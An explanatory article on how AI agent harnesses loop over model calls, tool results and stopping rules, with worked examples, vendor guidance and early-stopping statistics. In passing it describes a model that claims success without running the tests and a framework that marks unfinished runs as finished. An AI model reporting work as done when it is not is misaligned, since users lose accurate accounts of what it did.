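# Agent loops: how repeated model calls, tool results and stopping rules shape what AI agents do

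## What an agent loop is and where it came from

An AI agent is usually a language model that a program calls repeatedly. The program sends the model some text, reads the output, runs any action specified in the output, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until a stopping condition is met. Developers call this cycle the *agent loop*, and the program around the model the *harness* (or scaffold). The simplest loop takes about ten lines of code. Much of what users take for an agent's temperament, such as a habit of stopping early or continuing after the job is finished, can depend on the stopping condition in those lines.

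### What one model call does

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and produces more tokens. Tokens are integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, software translates the prompt into tokens, the model generates output tokens incrementally, and software translates those back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, for a single call.

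A single model call is not enough to get work done. The model retains nothing once the call ends, so a second call can build on the first only if its input includes the earlier text. The model also outputs only text, so it can write a perfect command for running a test suite but can't run the command by itself. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* says that without tools, the company's model Claude "can only respond with text".

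The harness makes up for both by keeping the record of the conversation and running programs. The developer gives the harness a set of tools and describes each one to the model by name, purpose and arguments. The shell tool in Codex, for instance, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. When the model produces a *tool call*, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in its arguments, the harness runs the tool and returns the outcome to the model as a *tool result*.

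The model and the harness are separate pieces of software, and a developer can change one without changing the other. Chen (2026) explains in *Unlocking the Codex harness* that a single harness runs underneath the Codex web app, command-line tool, editor extension and Mac app. Bolin notes that a user can also point the command-line tool at any service that implements the same programming interface.

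### The loop in ten lines

```
1   record = [instructions, tool definitions, user message]
2   repeat at most MAX_STEPS times:
3       output = call_model(record)
4       append output to record
5       if output contains no tool call:
6           return output to the user
7       for each tool call in output:
8           result = run_tool(tool call)
9           append result to record
10  return "stopped: step limit reached"
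```

Line 1 assembles the first input. Line 2 limits the number of model calls, though some harnesses omit this limit and Anthropic's development kit sets none by default. Line 3 is the only line that runs the model, and it passes in the whole record each time. Line 4 saves the output so that the next call includes the model's earlier words and requests.

Lines 5 and 6 are the stopping rule. Under this *no-tool-call rule*, the run ends at the first *text-only message*, which is output with words for a reader and no tool call. Otherwise, line 7 goes through the tool calls, since one output may contain several, and line 8 runs them. Files change and commands execute only at line 8. If a tool fails, the harness usually continues. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of an open development kit, describes a harness that returns the error to the model as a tool result so that the model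 can try something else. Line 9 adds each result to the record, and line 10 handles a run that reaches its ceiling before producing a text-only message.

One pass through lines 3 to 9 is a *step*. A *turn* is everything from the user's message until control returns to the user, and it often includes many steps.

GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, calls the harness "purely mechanical" and the model "the decision-maker for when to stop". That is a fair description of their roles while the loop runs, but it leaves out the developer, who chose in line 5 to treat output without a tool call as the end of the job. The developer could have chosen a different stopping rule.

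### A failing date test

Suppose a small Python project has a function that moves a date forward by one month:

```
def next_month(d):
    return d.replace(month=d.month + 1)
```

Given 31 January 2026, the function `next_month` tries to create the date 31 February, and Python raises an error. A test checks for 28 February 2026, so it fails. The user types, "The test for next_month is failing. Please fix it." The harness gives the model four tools, for searching the code, reading a file, editing a file and running tests.

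| Step | The model's input | The model's output | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool definitions, the user's message | Call: search for "next_month" | Two matching lines: the definition in `dates.py` and the assertion in `test_dates.py` |
| 2 | All of that, plus the search call and its result | Call: read `dates.py` | The text of the file |
| 3 | All of that, plus the read call and the file's text | Call: edit `dates.py` so that the day never exceeds the last day of the new month | "File saved" |
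| 4 | All of that, plus the edit call and the confirmation | Call: run the test | "1 passed" |
| 5 | All of that, plus the test call and its result | Text: "Fixed. next_month now uses the last day when the new month is shorter. The test passes." | None; the harness returns the message to the user |

The input at step 1 contains no code, so the model searches first. From step 4 on, the record contains the old text of `dates.py` and a description of the edit, but the model would have to read the file again to see its current text. The final claim that the test passes is supported by a tool result only because of step 4. If the model had made the same claim right after the edit, line 5 of the loop would have ended the run in the same way.

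The repair is also incomplete, because the function still tries to use month 13 for any date in December and fails. The test covers only January, and the ten lines check nothing beyond the model's output.

The task does not fix the number of steps. In a similar example from Anthropic's documentation, the model has to fix failing tests in `auth.ts`. It runs the tests first, reads two files in one step, and then edits and retests in one step. That run takes four model calls, while the date test took five.

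Vendors use "turn" to mean different things. GitHub defines a turn as a single model call and its consequences, so the date test took five turns by its count. Anthropic also treats each round trip as a turn, but its `max_turns` setting counts only turns with tool calls. The date test had four of those, and a limit of two would have stopped the run before the edit. In OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a turn is one user request and all the agent work that follows, so the whole run is one turn. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's Agents SDK, also equates a run with one "application-level turn", but it lists "max-turn limits" among the ways a run can fail, and there "turn" must mean something smaller. A limit of "20 turns" may therefore allow much more work in one product than in another.

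Because every call repeats the whole record, the total number of input tokens grows faster than the number of steps. If the first input has *s* tokens and each step adds *k*, the input at step *i* has *s* + (*i* − 1)*k* tokens, and a run of *n* steps sends *ns* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in all. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per step, five steps send 35,000 tokens and a hundred steps send 5.45 million. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in Codex. The main remedy is caching. As long as the new input begins with an exact copy of the old one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation, and the computation needed to run the model grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. Cached tokens still take up space in the context window, which a run of several hundred tool calls can fill. Codex then uses *compaction*, which replaces the record with a shorter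 one.

### From browsing commands to function calls

Researchers combined the parts of this loop between 2021 and 2023, and the early versions stopped in different ways. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the browser's state and issued one command from a short list: search, follow a link, find text on the page, quote a passage, scroll or go back. Two other commands ended browsing, one to start writing the answer and the other to reject the question as nonsensical or controversial. Browsing also stopped when the model reached the maximum number of actions (100 in the evaluations) or the maximum total length of quotations.

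WebGPT had no equivalent of the text-only message. The harness treated any output outside the list of commands as an invalid action, which counted against the allowance but had no other effect. Each step began with a fresh context instead of a growing record, so the summary was the model's only memory of what it had done. A model trained on ordinary text was unfamiliar with the command format, so the researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time.

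Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, did without most of that training. They left the weights of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, unchanged and put a handful of worked examples in the prompt, each alternating thoughts, actions and observations. Formally, they enlarged the set of available actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. An output from *L*, called a thought, changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but it joins the context, where later outputs can draw on it. For questions about Wikipedia, the outside actions were `search`, `lookup` and `finish`, which gave the answer. One sample question is about the elevation of the area into which the eastern part of the Colorado orogeny extends. The demonstration searches for the orogeny, looks up "eastern sector", searches twice for the High Plains, and ends with Finish[1,800 to 7,000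 ft].

Thoughts helped most on long tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71 percent of games, against 45 percent for the best prompt with actions alone. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the figures were 40 and 30 percent. The gain was small on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, where ReAct scored 27.4 percent and actions alone scored 25.7. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning without tools did slightly better there, at 29.4 percent. The ReAct paper credits the closed loop itself to Inner Monologue, a robotics project from earlier in 2022 that fed observations from the environment back to the model.

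A ReAct run continued after free text and ended only when the model called `finish` or the run reached a cap on steps. AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, also had an explicit command for ending the run, but it dropped most of the human supervision. The user supplied a goal, and the program called GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 in a loop, with access to files, code and the web. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the command list, in which number 19 is "Do Nothing" and number 20 is "Task Complete (Shutdown)", which takes a reason as its argument.

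AutoGPT drew a lot of attention, but its measured results were modest. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested agents of this style on 50 WebShop instructions. With GPT-4, the agent bought the right product in 24 percent of cases. With GPT-3.5, it bought something in 86 percent of cases but the right product in only 12 percent, so completing a purchase was poor evidence of success. Vicuna, an open model, scored zero because it could not produce output in the required format. The sample was small, and the agents had only 20 steps each, but the Vicuna result still points to a weakness of every loop of that period. The harness had to extract commands from ordinary generated text, so a model that got the format wrong could not act.

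The remedy was to train models to use the format. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect when a function was needed and respond with its arguments in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Developers described their functions in the request and still ran them in their own code. Willison (2023), a software developer, wrote the same day that the feature was "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern" with models fine-tuned to execute it.

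The announcement did not specify a stopping rule. But once tool requests had their own format, a harness could distinguish them from prose without any special command, and an ordinary reply became a convenient sign that the model had nothing more to run. This explanation is inferred from the design, but vendors' documentation now states the rule explicitly. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* defines a "final output" as text of the desired type with no tool calls, and Anthropic, GitHub and Strands Agents describe the same default. Some agents still support explicit endings as well, such as GitHub's, which has a `task_complete` tool.

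Bolin's January 2026 account of Codex describes a current version of the loop. The first input contains the tool definitions, general instructions, rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current directory, and finally the user's request. When the model requests a tool, the harness appends the model's reasoning (encrypted, with a readable summary), the tool call and the tool result, with an identifier linking the result to its call. It then queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. That message often reports finished work, in which case the main product is the changed code on the user's machine. It may also be a question for the user. Either way, the harness shows the message and waits for a reply.

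## How the harness reads model output as "continue" or "stop"

To apply line 5 of the loop, the harness must determine whether the output contains a tool call, but the model produces only tokens. Some are special tokens that mark where a message or tool call ends. The serving software, which runs the model, parses the tokens into structured fields. The programming interface then passes those fields to the harness, usually with a *stop reason*, a short label for why generation ended.

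### A tool call in the Harmony format

Developers who reach a model through a company's interface rarely see the special tokens. OpenAI published them for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, because anyone who runs those models has to handle the tokens. In *OpenAI Harmony Response Format*, OpenAI (2025) lists seven, of which three can close a message:

| Special token | ID | Where the model puts it | What the serving software does next |
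|---|---|---|---|
| End marker | 200007 | After a complete message, such as a passage of reasoning | Keeps generating |
| Call marker | 200012 | After the arguments of a tool call | Stops generating, so that the tool can run |
| Return marker | 200002 | After the final answer | Stops generating |

The other four mark the start of a message, the start of its content, the data type of a tool call's arguments, and the *channel*. The channel separates reasoning ("analysis") from most tool calls ("commentary") and from the answer for the user ("final").

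In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first generates a message in the analysis channel about needing the function `get_current_weather`, and closes it with the end marker. Generation continues with a second message, whose header gives the commentary channel, the function as recipient and JSON as the data type. The content is `{"location":"San Francisco"}`, followed by the call marker. The serving software stops generation at that marker. The harness runs the function and appends a tool message with the result, `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}`.

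If a gpt-oss model had fixed the failing date test, its first four outputs would have ended in token 200012 and its fifth, the report to the user, in token 200002.

### Tool calls that get lost on the way

The serving software has to format the input the way the model saw it in training, and it has to parse the output. A mistake in either step can make the model appear to stop too early.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* documents a severe case. vLLM is an open-source serving program, and an engineer used it to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on about 4,000 test requests. Through Moonshot's own interface, 1,286 responses had the stop reason `tool_calls` and 2,679 had `stop`. On vLLM the figures were 248 and 3,705. A harness with the no-tool-call rule would have treated roughly a thousand more outputs as final.

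The engineer found three faults. vLLM left out the end of the prompt, the part that opens the assistant's message, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty text fields into lists, and the code for those lists ended up in the prompt. Finally, its parser required identifiers of the form `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser failed and discarded an otherwise valid call. After repairs, mainly to the formatting, the number of valid tool calls rose from 218 to about 1,000 without retraining. More than 300 calls still failed validation, some because the model called tools that appeared in the history but not in the current request. Moonshot's own service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can generate.

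Rarer faults are harder to spot. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports that a later Kimi model, under heavy load, occasionally produced an end-of-output token in the middle of its reasoning, so the response arrived without the tool call and with the finish reason `stop` or `length`. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls* recommends capturing the raw output in such cases, because model faults and parser faults usually look the same in the finished response. For gpt-oss, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) points developers to a test of whether a provider's tool calls work, and warns that a wrongly formatted prompt will at least make those calls worse. A developer whose agent keeps stopping early should therefore rule out the serving software before blaming the model.

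### Stop reasons and the right response to each

Once the output has come through intact, the interface attaches its label. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven for Claude:

| Stop reason | What happened | What a correct harness does |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model completed its response | Uses the response |
| `tool_use` | The model requested a tool that the harness must run | Runs every requested tool, returns one result per call and calls the model again |
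| `max_tokens` | The output reached the length limit in the request | Continues the response or raises the limit; if the limit cut off a tool call, repeats the request with a higher one |
| `pause_turn` | Tools on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, reached their limit of iterations (10 by default) | Sends the response back unchanged so that the model can continue |
| `refusal` | The model declined, or a safety classifier intervened | Reads the policy category and retries on another model |
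| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The output filled the context window | Treats the output as cut off |
| `stop_sequence` | The model produced a string that the developer had chosen as an end mark | Checks which string it was |

Only `end_turn` means the model finished its response normally, but several other labels can accompany an output with no tool call. The ten-line loop doesn't check the label, so it treats every such output as the end of the job. Suppose the limit is 1,024 tokens and the model uses them all explaining how months differ in length, before it gets to the edit. The loop would return the unfinished explanation as the final answer and leave `dates.py` unchanged.

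Anthropic advises developers to check the stop reason every time, but the shortest sample loop in the same guide treats any response with a stop reason other than `tool_use` as final, which is fine for a demonstration with short answers. Featherless' *FinishReason*, part of the documentation for an agent loop library, describes a compromise in which the loop continues whenever there are tool calls but also records the stop reason, so that truncated answers can be identified.

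A response with the stop reason `tool_use` may contain both a tool call for the harness to run and a web search that Anthropic's servers have not yet run. The harness must then send back only its own tool results. If it adds text after them, the text ends the model's turn and the request fails with an error. When no search is pending, text after the tool results doesn't cause an error, but it can lead to an empty reply.

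Other companies use different sets of labels for why a model's output ended. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* includes a value for an invalid function call, and Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, has one for too many tool calls in a row. A harness that supports several providers has to translate these labels itself.

### Text and a tool call in the same output

Models often explain what they are about to do and then do it in the same output. Harmony has a name for such text, a "preamble", and OpenAI's example is a three-point action plan followed directly by a call to generate the first file. A harness that takes any text as the end of the run will stop there:

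```
# Wrong: any text ends the run
if output.text:
    return output.text

# Right: the run ends only when there is no tool call
if not output.tool_calls:
    return output.text
```

In the date test, the model might introduce its edit at step 3 with "The day can exceed the length of the next month, so I'll cap it." Under the wrong rule, the harness would send the user that sentence and never make the edit. A model that calls tools without comment never triggers this bug, so it can go unnoticed for months. It may appear only when the developer switches to a model that comments more often, which will then seem to stop too early.

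Official examples contain versions of this mistake. *Loop Control*, from Vercel's AI SDK toolkit, includes a hand-written loop that stops as soon as a response contains text. If the response also contains a tool call, the model never receives the result. The first Python sample in Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* checks only the first part of the response for a function call. If text comes before the call, the sample prints "No function call found in the response." A later comment in the same guide warns that the call may not be in the first part.

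It is safer to check the whole output for tool calls. OpenAI's *Function calling* says that a response may contain zero, one or several calls and recommends assuming several. In the forum thread *Function call with finish_reason of stop*, developers report responses that contained tool calls but had the stop reason `stop`. One participant advises never using the stop reason to choose between showing text and running a function.

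This is compatible with Anthropic's advice to check the stop reason every time, because the content shows whether there is a tool to run, while the stop reason shows whether the output is complete. A well-designed harness first checks for truncation, since half a tool call is not safe to run. It then runs any complete tool calls. It uses the stop reason to tell a finished answer from a pause or a refusal only when there are no tool calls.

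### The stopping rule in symbols

Let *h*ₜ be the history at step *t*, meaning everything in the model's input. The model's output *y*ₜ is a sample from a probability distribution that depends on that history:

*y*ₜ ~ π(· | *h*ₜ)

The harness then applies a rule *s*(*h*ₜ, *y*ₜ) with three possible values: continue, stop, or hand back to the user. If the value is "continue", the harness runs the tools, obtains results *r*ₜ and forms the next history by appending both, so *h*ₜ₊₁ = (*h*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *r*ₜ). The run ends at the stopping time

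*T* = min { *t* : *s*(*h*ₜ, *y*ₜ) ≠ continue }

The no-tool-call rule gives "continue" exactly when *y*ₜ contains a tool call. It does not distinguish the other two values, because "The test passes" and "Which calendar do you use?" are both text-only messages. Some harnesses partly separate them. The AI SDK's loop, for instance, also ends and returns control when a tool call needs a person's approval, even though the rule would give "continue".

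Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the model, given *h*ₜ, produces a text-only message and so ends the run at step *t*. If *p* were the same at every step, a run would get through *n* steps with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a task needs 50 steps with tool calls, and the model has a 1 percent chance of writing a text-only message at each, the run gets through all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. Roughly two runs in five therefore stop prematurely, compared with about one in ten for a ten-step task. In practice *p*ₜ changes with the history, but the calculation shows why a slight tendency to pause and report matters much more in long tasks.

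Training largely determines *p*ₜ. OpenAI recommends ending gpt-oss training examples with the return marker, but replacing it with the end marker in stored conversations. A model learns from such examples when an answer is complete, just as it learns which word comes next. Two models in the same harness can therefore stop at very different points. The developer can still shift *p*ₜ through the instructions, or force it to zero. OpenAI's setting `tool_choice: "required"` makes the model call at least one tool in every response, so the no-tool-call rule can never end the run and the harness needs another stop signal.

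### Where the stop signal comes from

There are five common sources: the presence or absence of a tool call, a call to one particular tool, a marker in the text, a check by the program itself, and a limit. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, a study of how well models report their own progress, surveyed 17 agent frameworks and recorded which signal each one reads. Sorted by source, their entries look like this:

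| Source of the signal | Frameworks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No tool call in the output | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph's ready-made agent, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno | Agno leaves its loop when no tool calls remain |
| A named tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic version) | smolagents requires a call to `final_answer` |
| A marker in the text | CAMEL, AutoGen | CAMEL looks for the string `CAMEL_TASK_DONE` |
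| A signal from the model, exact form undocumented | MetaGPT, Mastra | MetaGPT runs until the model's role "thinks it is time to stop" |
| The program's own state | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify | LlamaIndex stops when a step of the workflow returns a `StopEvent` |
| A limit | Semantic Kernel | Five iterations by default |
| Normal ending undocumented | CrewAI | The documentation gives only a maximum number of iterations |

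In 13 of the 17 frameworks, something the model generates ends the run in ordinary use. In three, the framework's own code decides when to stop. Many frameworks combine ways of stopping, typically a signal from the model with a limit as a backstop. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover a range of designs rather than at random, so these counts can't be used to estimate how many agents in use work each way. They also relied mainly on documentation, and defaults change.

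Of the ways to stop a run, a text marker is the easiest to trigger by accident. One sample in the AI SDK's documentation stops the run when any step's text contains "ANSWER:", so a model that wrote "I'll give my ANSWER: line after checking the price" would end the run before checking. Having the model call a named tool to stop avoids this, because the harness reacts only to a structured call. A limit is certain to end the run, but reaching it doesn't show whether the task is done.

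A check by the program needs the actual state of the files or the database, which neither *h*ₜ nor *y*ₜ contains. Wang and colleagues represent this state as a separate variable. In the date test, the harness could run the test itself after every step and stop as soon as it passed. The model would still influence *T* through its edits, but it could no longer end the run by claiming success.

Wang and colleagues also read the source code of five deployed products: Home Assistant for home automation, Pipecat and LiveKit Agents for voice, Pydantic AI, and the coding agent OpenHands. All five check the structure of tool calls rather than a text marker to determine whether to continue. The two voice systems also check the tool result. If a tool returns nothing, LiveKit Agents does not require another reply from the model, and Pipecat does not call the model again. A developer who writes a tool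 that saves a file and returns nothing may therefore end the loop unintentionally.

In OpenHands, a text-only message sets the run's status to `FINISHED`, which the code defines as having completed the current task. A dedicated detector assigns a separate status, `STUCK`, to runs that loop or can't proceed. If an agent stops halfway to describe its plan, OpenHands therefore records the run as finished, and anyone who measures success by counting finished runs will include it.

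## Ending the run when the model calls no tool

Under the no-tool-call rule, any message to the user ends the run unless the model calls a tool in the same output. This applies to progress reports, plans and questions as well as finished answers.

### Messages that end the run too soon

In the date test, the model could write any of these messages without a tool call, and the loop would stop each time:

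| Text-only message | State of the task | Should the run end here? |
|---|---|---|
| "Fixed. The test passes." | Edited and tested | Yes |
| "The day can exceed the length of the next month, so the function should cap it." | Diagnosed, not edited | Only if the user asked for a diagnosis |
| "Should December roll over into the next year?" | Waiting for an answer | Yes, if someone is there to answer |
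| "Shall I apply this change?" | Not edited | No, the user has already asked for the fix |
| "I've updated next_month. I'll now run the tests." | Edited, not tested | No |

The last message can do the most damage. Suppose the model's edit at step 3 looks like this, in a file that never imports Python's `calendar` module:

```
def next_month(d):
    last = calendar.monthrange(d.year, d.month + 1)[1]
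    return d.replace(month=d.month + 1, day=min(d.day, last))
```

At step 4 the model writes that it will now run the tests, but its output contains no tool call, so the loop returns the message to the user. The new function fails for every date because `calendar` is undefined, whereas the original worked for 15 March. Running the tests would have exposed the mistake, and the model would probably have fixed it in the next step.

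Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that, deep into a long session, the model occasionally ends a turn with "I'll now run X" and no tool call, or asks permission when it already has enough to proceed. Replying "continue" restarts it. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the same behavior in the next model, with "Next, I'll …" and "Shall I apply this?" as typical last lines. Anthropic adds that such pauses suit pair programming, where a person is there to reply. In an overnight job, a pause like this stops the work.

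### How a small chance adds up

Call a text-only message *stray* if it comes before the task is finished, and let *q* be the chance of one at each step. With a constant *q* and independent steps, the survival formula (1 − *q*)ⁿ gives:

| Chance per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost none |

If *q* is 1 percent per step, half of all runs have stopped by step 69. For 90 percent of runs to get through 100 steps, *q* has to be about 0.1 percent.

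How much this matters depends on whether a user is there to restart the run. Suppose the model has a 1 percent chance of sending a stray message at each step of a 100-step task. If it resumes whenever the user types "continue", the user has to do so about once per task on average, which is a minor annoyance. Without a user, 63 percent of these runs end unfinished.

In real runs *q* isn't constant, so the overall chance of survival is the product (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₙ), and how the *q*s vary matters as well as their average.

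Anthropic says Fable 5 stops early "deep into a long session", which suggests that *q* rises as a run gets longer. If *q* is zero for the first 50 steps and 2 percent afterwards, a 100-step run avoids stopping early 36 percent of the time, almost the same as with a constant 1 percent, but a 20-step run never stops early. A developer who tested only short tasks would not see the problem. The harness can also raise *q*. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 sometimes offers to summarise and hand off its work in very long sessions, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens.

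The chance *q* also differs between tasks, so using its average in the simple formula underestimates how many runs survive. If *q* is zero for half of all tasks and 2 percent for the other half, the average is 1 percent. The formula then gives a survival rate of 37 percent for 100-step runs, but the actual rate is 57 percent.

The model is more likely to leave out a tool call by mistake when it is writing an update for the user. If it writes an update every third step and leaves out the tool call in 3 percent of those updates, a 100-step run has 33 chances to end early and about a 37 percent chance of reaching the last step. Under these assumptions, a prompt that asks for more updates makes the run more likely to end early.

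### Preambles and the phase field

A preamble is harmless as long as the tool call follows in the same output. OpenAI's advice on asking for preambles has changed direction since 2025, which shows how closely a model's typical behavior and the stopping rule depend on each other.

In its *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (23 September 2025), OpenAI tells developers using this version of GPT-5, which it trained for coding agents, to remove any request for preambles, because the model does not support them and asking for them makes it stop before the task is complete. OpenAI does not quantify this effect. To keep users informed, it runs a separate summarizer that produces progress summaries for display.

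GPT-5-Codex had probably learned to write to the user only at the end of a job, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly. When a prompt demands a message at the start, the model probably stops after writing it because such messages almost always came at the end in its training.

In a later guide to its Codex models, OpenAI extended the advice to upfront plans and other status updates, which "can cause the model to stop abruptly". In the guide's starter prompt, OpenAI tells the model to record plans with a tool called `update_plan`, which marks each item as pending, in progress or completed, and not to send separate messages about the plan in the middle of a turn. Since updating the plan is a tool call, the loop continues. OpenAI also tells the model not to commit to tests or broad refactors unless it will do them now.

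The same guide introduces a different remedy for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's interface attaches a `phase` field to the model's messages. Its value can be "commentary" for an update, "final_answer" for the closing message, or null. The first two values closely match the commentary and final channels of the Harmony format. OpenAI describes the field as a way to prevent early stopping when a prompt asks for preambles.

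A harness could use the label like this:

```
if output.tool_calls:
    run the tools, append the results, call the model again
elif output.phase == "commentary":
    show the text to the user, call the model again
else:
    return the text and stop
```

The middle branch follows from what the labels mean and is not OpenAI's code. It needs a limit, because a model could keep producing commentary without doing any work.

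A harness that resends the conversation itself must also include the labels on earlier messages. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* explains that without them, the model may confuse working commentary with a completed answer, and preambles can end up as final answers. A developer who saves only the text of each message can therefore accidentally bring back early stopping. OpenAI says this affects a small number of long or tool-heavy workflows.

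Once the field was in place, OpenAI reversed its advice. *Using GPT-5.4* recommends preambles and says they "boost tool-calling accuracy", again without giving a figure. One of its sample prompts for coding agents asks for an update roughly every 30 seconds. *Using GPT-5.5* recommends a sentence or two before the first tool call of a longer task, mainly so that the user sees a response sooner.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* still includes the older warning, telling developers who are moving to the model to remove all requests for preambles. Further down, it says that starting with this model, developers can prompt for such updates. The first instruction is probably left over from earlier models. Until OpenAI removes it, developers who follow the migration steps will switch off a feature that the rest of the guide explains how to use.

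A tool can also let a model report progress without ending the turn. For Fable 5, Anthropic suggests one called `send_to_user`, whose only argument is a message. The harness displays the message word for word and returns an acknowledgement as the tool result, so the loop continues. Fable 5 rarely calls the tool unless the system prompt explains when to use it.

Fable 5.1's short notes between tool calls arrive in "thinking" blocks, which are empty unless the harness requests their contents. A user may therefore see no updates for several minutes even though the model has been writing them. Anthropic recommends checking this setting before asking the model to write more.

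### Text after a tool result and empty replies

The harness can also cause an early stop by adding text to the message that returns a tool result. Anthropic's interface gives that message the user's role, so the added text looks as though the user wrote it right after the tool finished.

Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* illustrates this with a calculator. Claude calls the tool to add 1,234 and 5,678, the tool returns 6,912, and the harness adds the text "Here's the result". Claude may then reply with two or three tokens and no content, with the stop reason `end_turn`. According to Anthropic, the conversation now shows user text after every tool result, and Claude ends its turn to follow that pattern. An earlier version of the page describes Claude as learning to expect the text. This learning happens within the conversation and doesn't change the model's weights.

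Independence also fails because each added sentence becomes an example for every later step. A harness that repeats a reminder after each tool result may therefore raise *q* as the run goes on.

In the date test, a harness might add "Remember to keep your answer short" after the tool result "File saved". If Claude then returned an empty reply, the ten-line loop would stop because the reply contained no tool call, and the user would get a blank message. Claude would have edited `dates.py` without testing the change or telling the user about it.

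Anthropic's main fix for empty replies is to send tool results with no text after them. Sending the empty reply back unchanged doesn't help, because the turn is still recorded as finished. If empty replies persist, the harness can add a new user message such as "Please continue", which Anthropic calls a last resort.

Anthropic's newer advice partly conflicts with this. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* suggests adding a reminder after each set of tool results to get the model to request several independent tools at once. It recommends using a temporary system message, which the model no longer sees once a later user message arrives, so old copies can't build up into a pattern. That feature is in beta, and Anthropic tells developers without access to put the reminder in a text block after the tool results, where the page on stop reasons says never to put one. Fable 5.1 may be less sensitive to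 such text, but Anthropic does not say so. A developer who needs the reminder should count empty replies with and without it.

### Instructions to keep going

The simplest way to reduce stray messages is to ask the model not to send them. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, for a model from April 2025, recommends telling the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" before it ends its turn. A longer sample prompt also tells the model to "ACTUALLY make the tool call" when it says it will make one. OpenAI had evidently seen the failure in the date example by then.

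The guide reports a gain of "close to 20%" on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs real faults in open-source software. OpenAI measured that gain with three instructions together, though people often attribute it to persistence alone. The instructions told the model to persist, to read files with its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each call and reflect on the results. In a separate comparison, OpenAI credits explicit planning with a 4 percent increase. Subtraction can't isolate the effect of persistence, because the instructions may overlap or reinforce one another.

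It's also unclear whether "20%" means percentage points or a relative increase. GPT-4.1 solved 55 percent of the problems in OpenAI's harness. If that is the score with all three instructions, the score without them was about 35 percent assuming percentage points, or 46 percent assuming a relative increase. Either would be a large gain from a few sentences, but the result comes from an internal test of a model that is now several generations old.

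OpenAI has kept giving this kind of advice. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* uses nearly the same wording and suggests combining it with a higher reasoning setting. *Using GPT-5.4* adds that the model should treat a task as incomplete until it has covered every requested item or marked it as blocked, and should keep calling tools until verification passes. *Using GPT-6*, the guide for the current generation, warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask. It suggests a prompt that tells the model not to stop after proposing a plan or offering to continue.

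Anthropic's version of the prompt for Fable 5.1 begins, "The user is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". It then tells the model to check its last paragraph before ending the turn. If that paragraph is a plan, a question or a promise of work not yet done, the model should do the work with tool calls. Anthropic advises developers to keep the opening sentence as written because much of the prompt's effect comes from it.

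That detail helps explain why such prompts work. The model receives the conversation and the tool definitions but not the loop's code, so its input may not show that writing "I'll now run the tests" without calling a tool will end the run. In ordinary conversation, a person who says this usually goes on to do it. A persistence instruction describes how the harness will treat such a message. This explanation is an inference from Anthropic's observation, and no published comparison has tested it in isolation.

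Even a modest reduction in *q* would matter in long tasks. If an instruction lowered *q* from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the chance of a run lasting 100 steps would rise from 37 to 82 percent. These rates are illustrative because neither company has published real ones.

The same instructions can also keep the model from stopping when the user would want it to. Anthropic warns that its prompt may make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. OpenAI's starter prompt for Codex tells the model to persist, but to stop and summarise if it keeps rereading or re-editing the same files without clear progress. *Using GPT-5.5* suggests that the model check after each result whether it can already answer the core request with useful evidence, and answer if it can.

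### What training inside the loop rewards

Training shapes a model's default behaviour, which a prompt changes only for one run. Training a model inside this kind of loop arguably teaches it to work silently.

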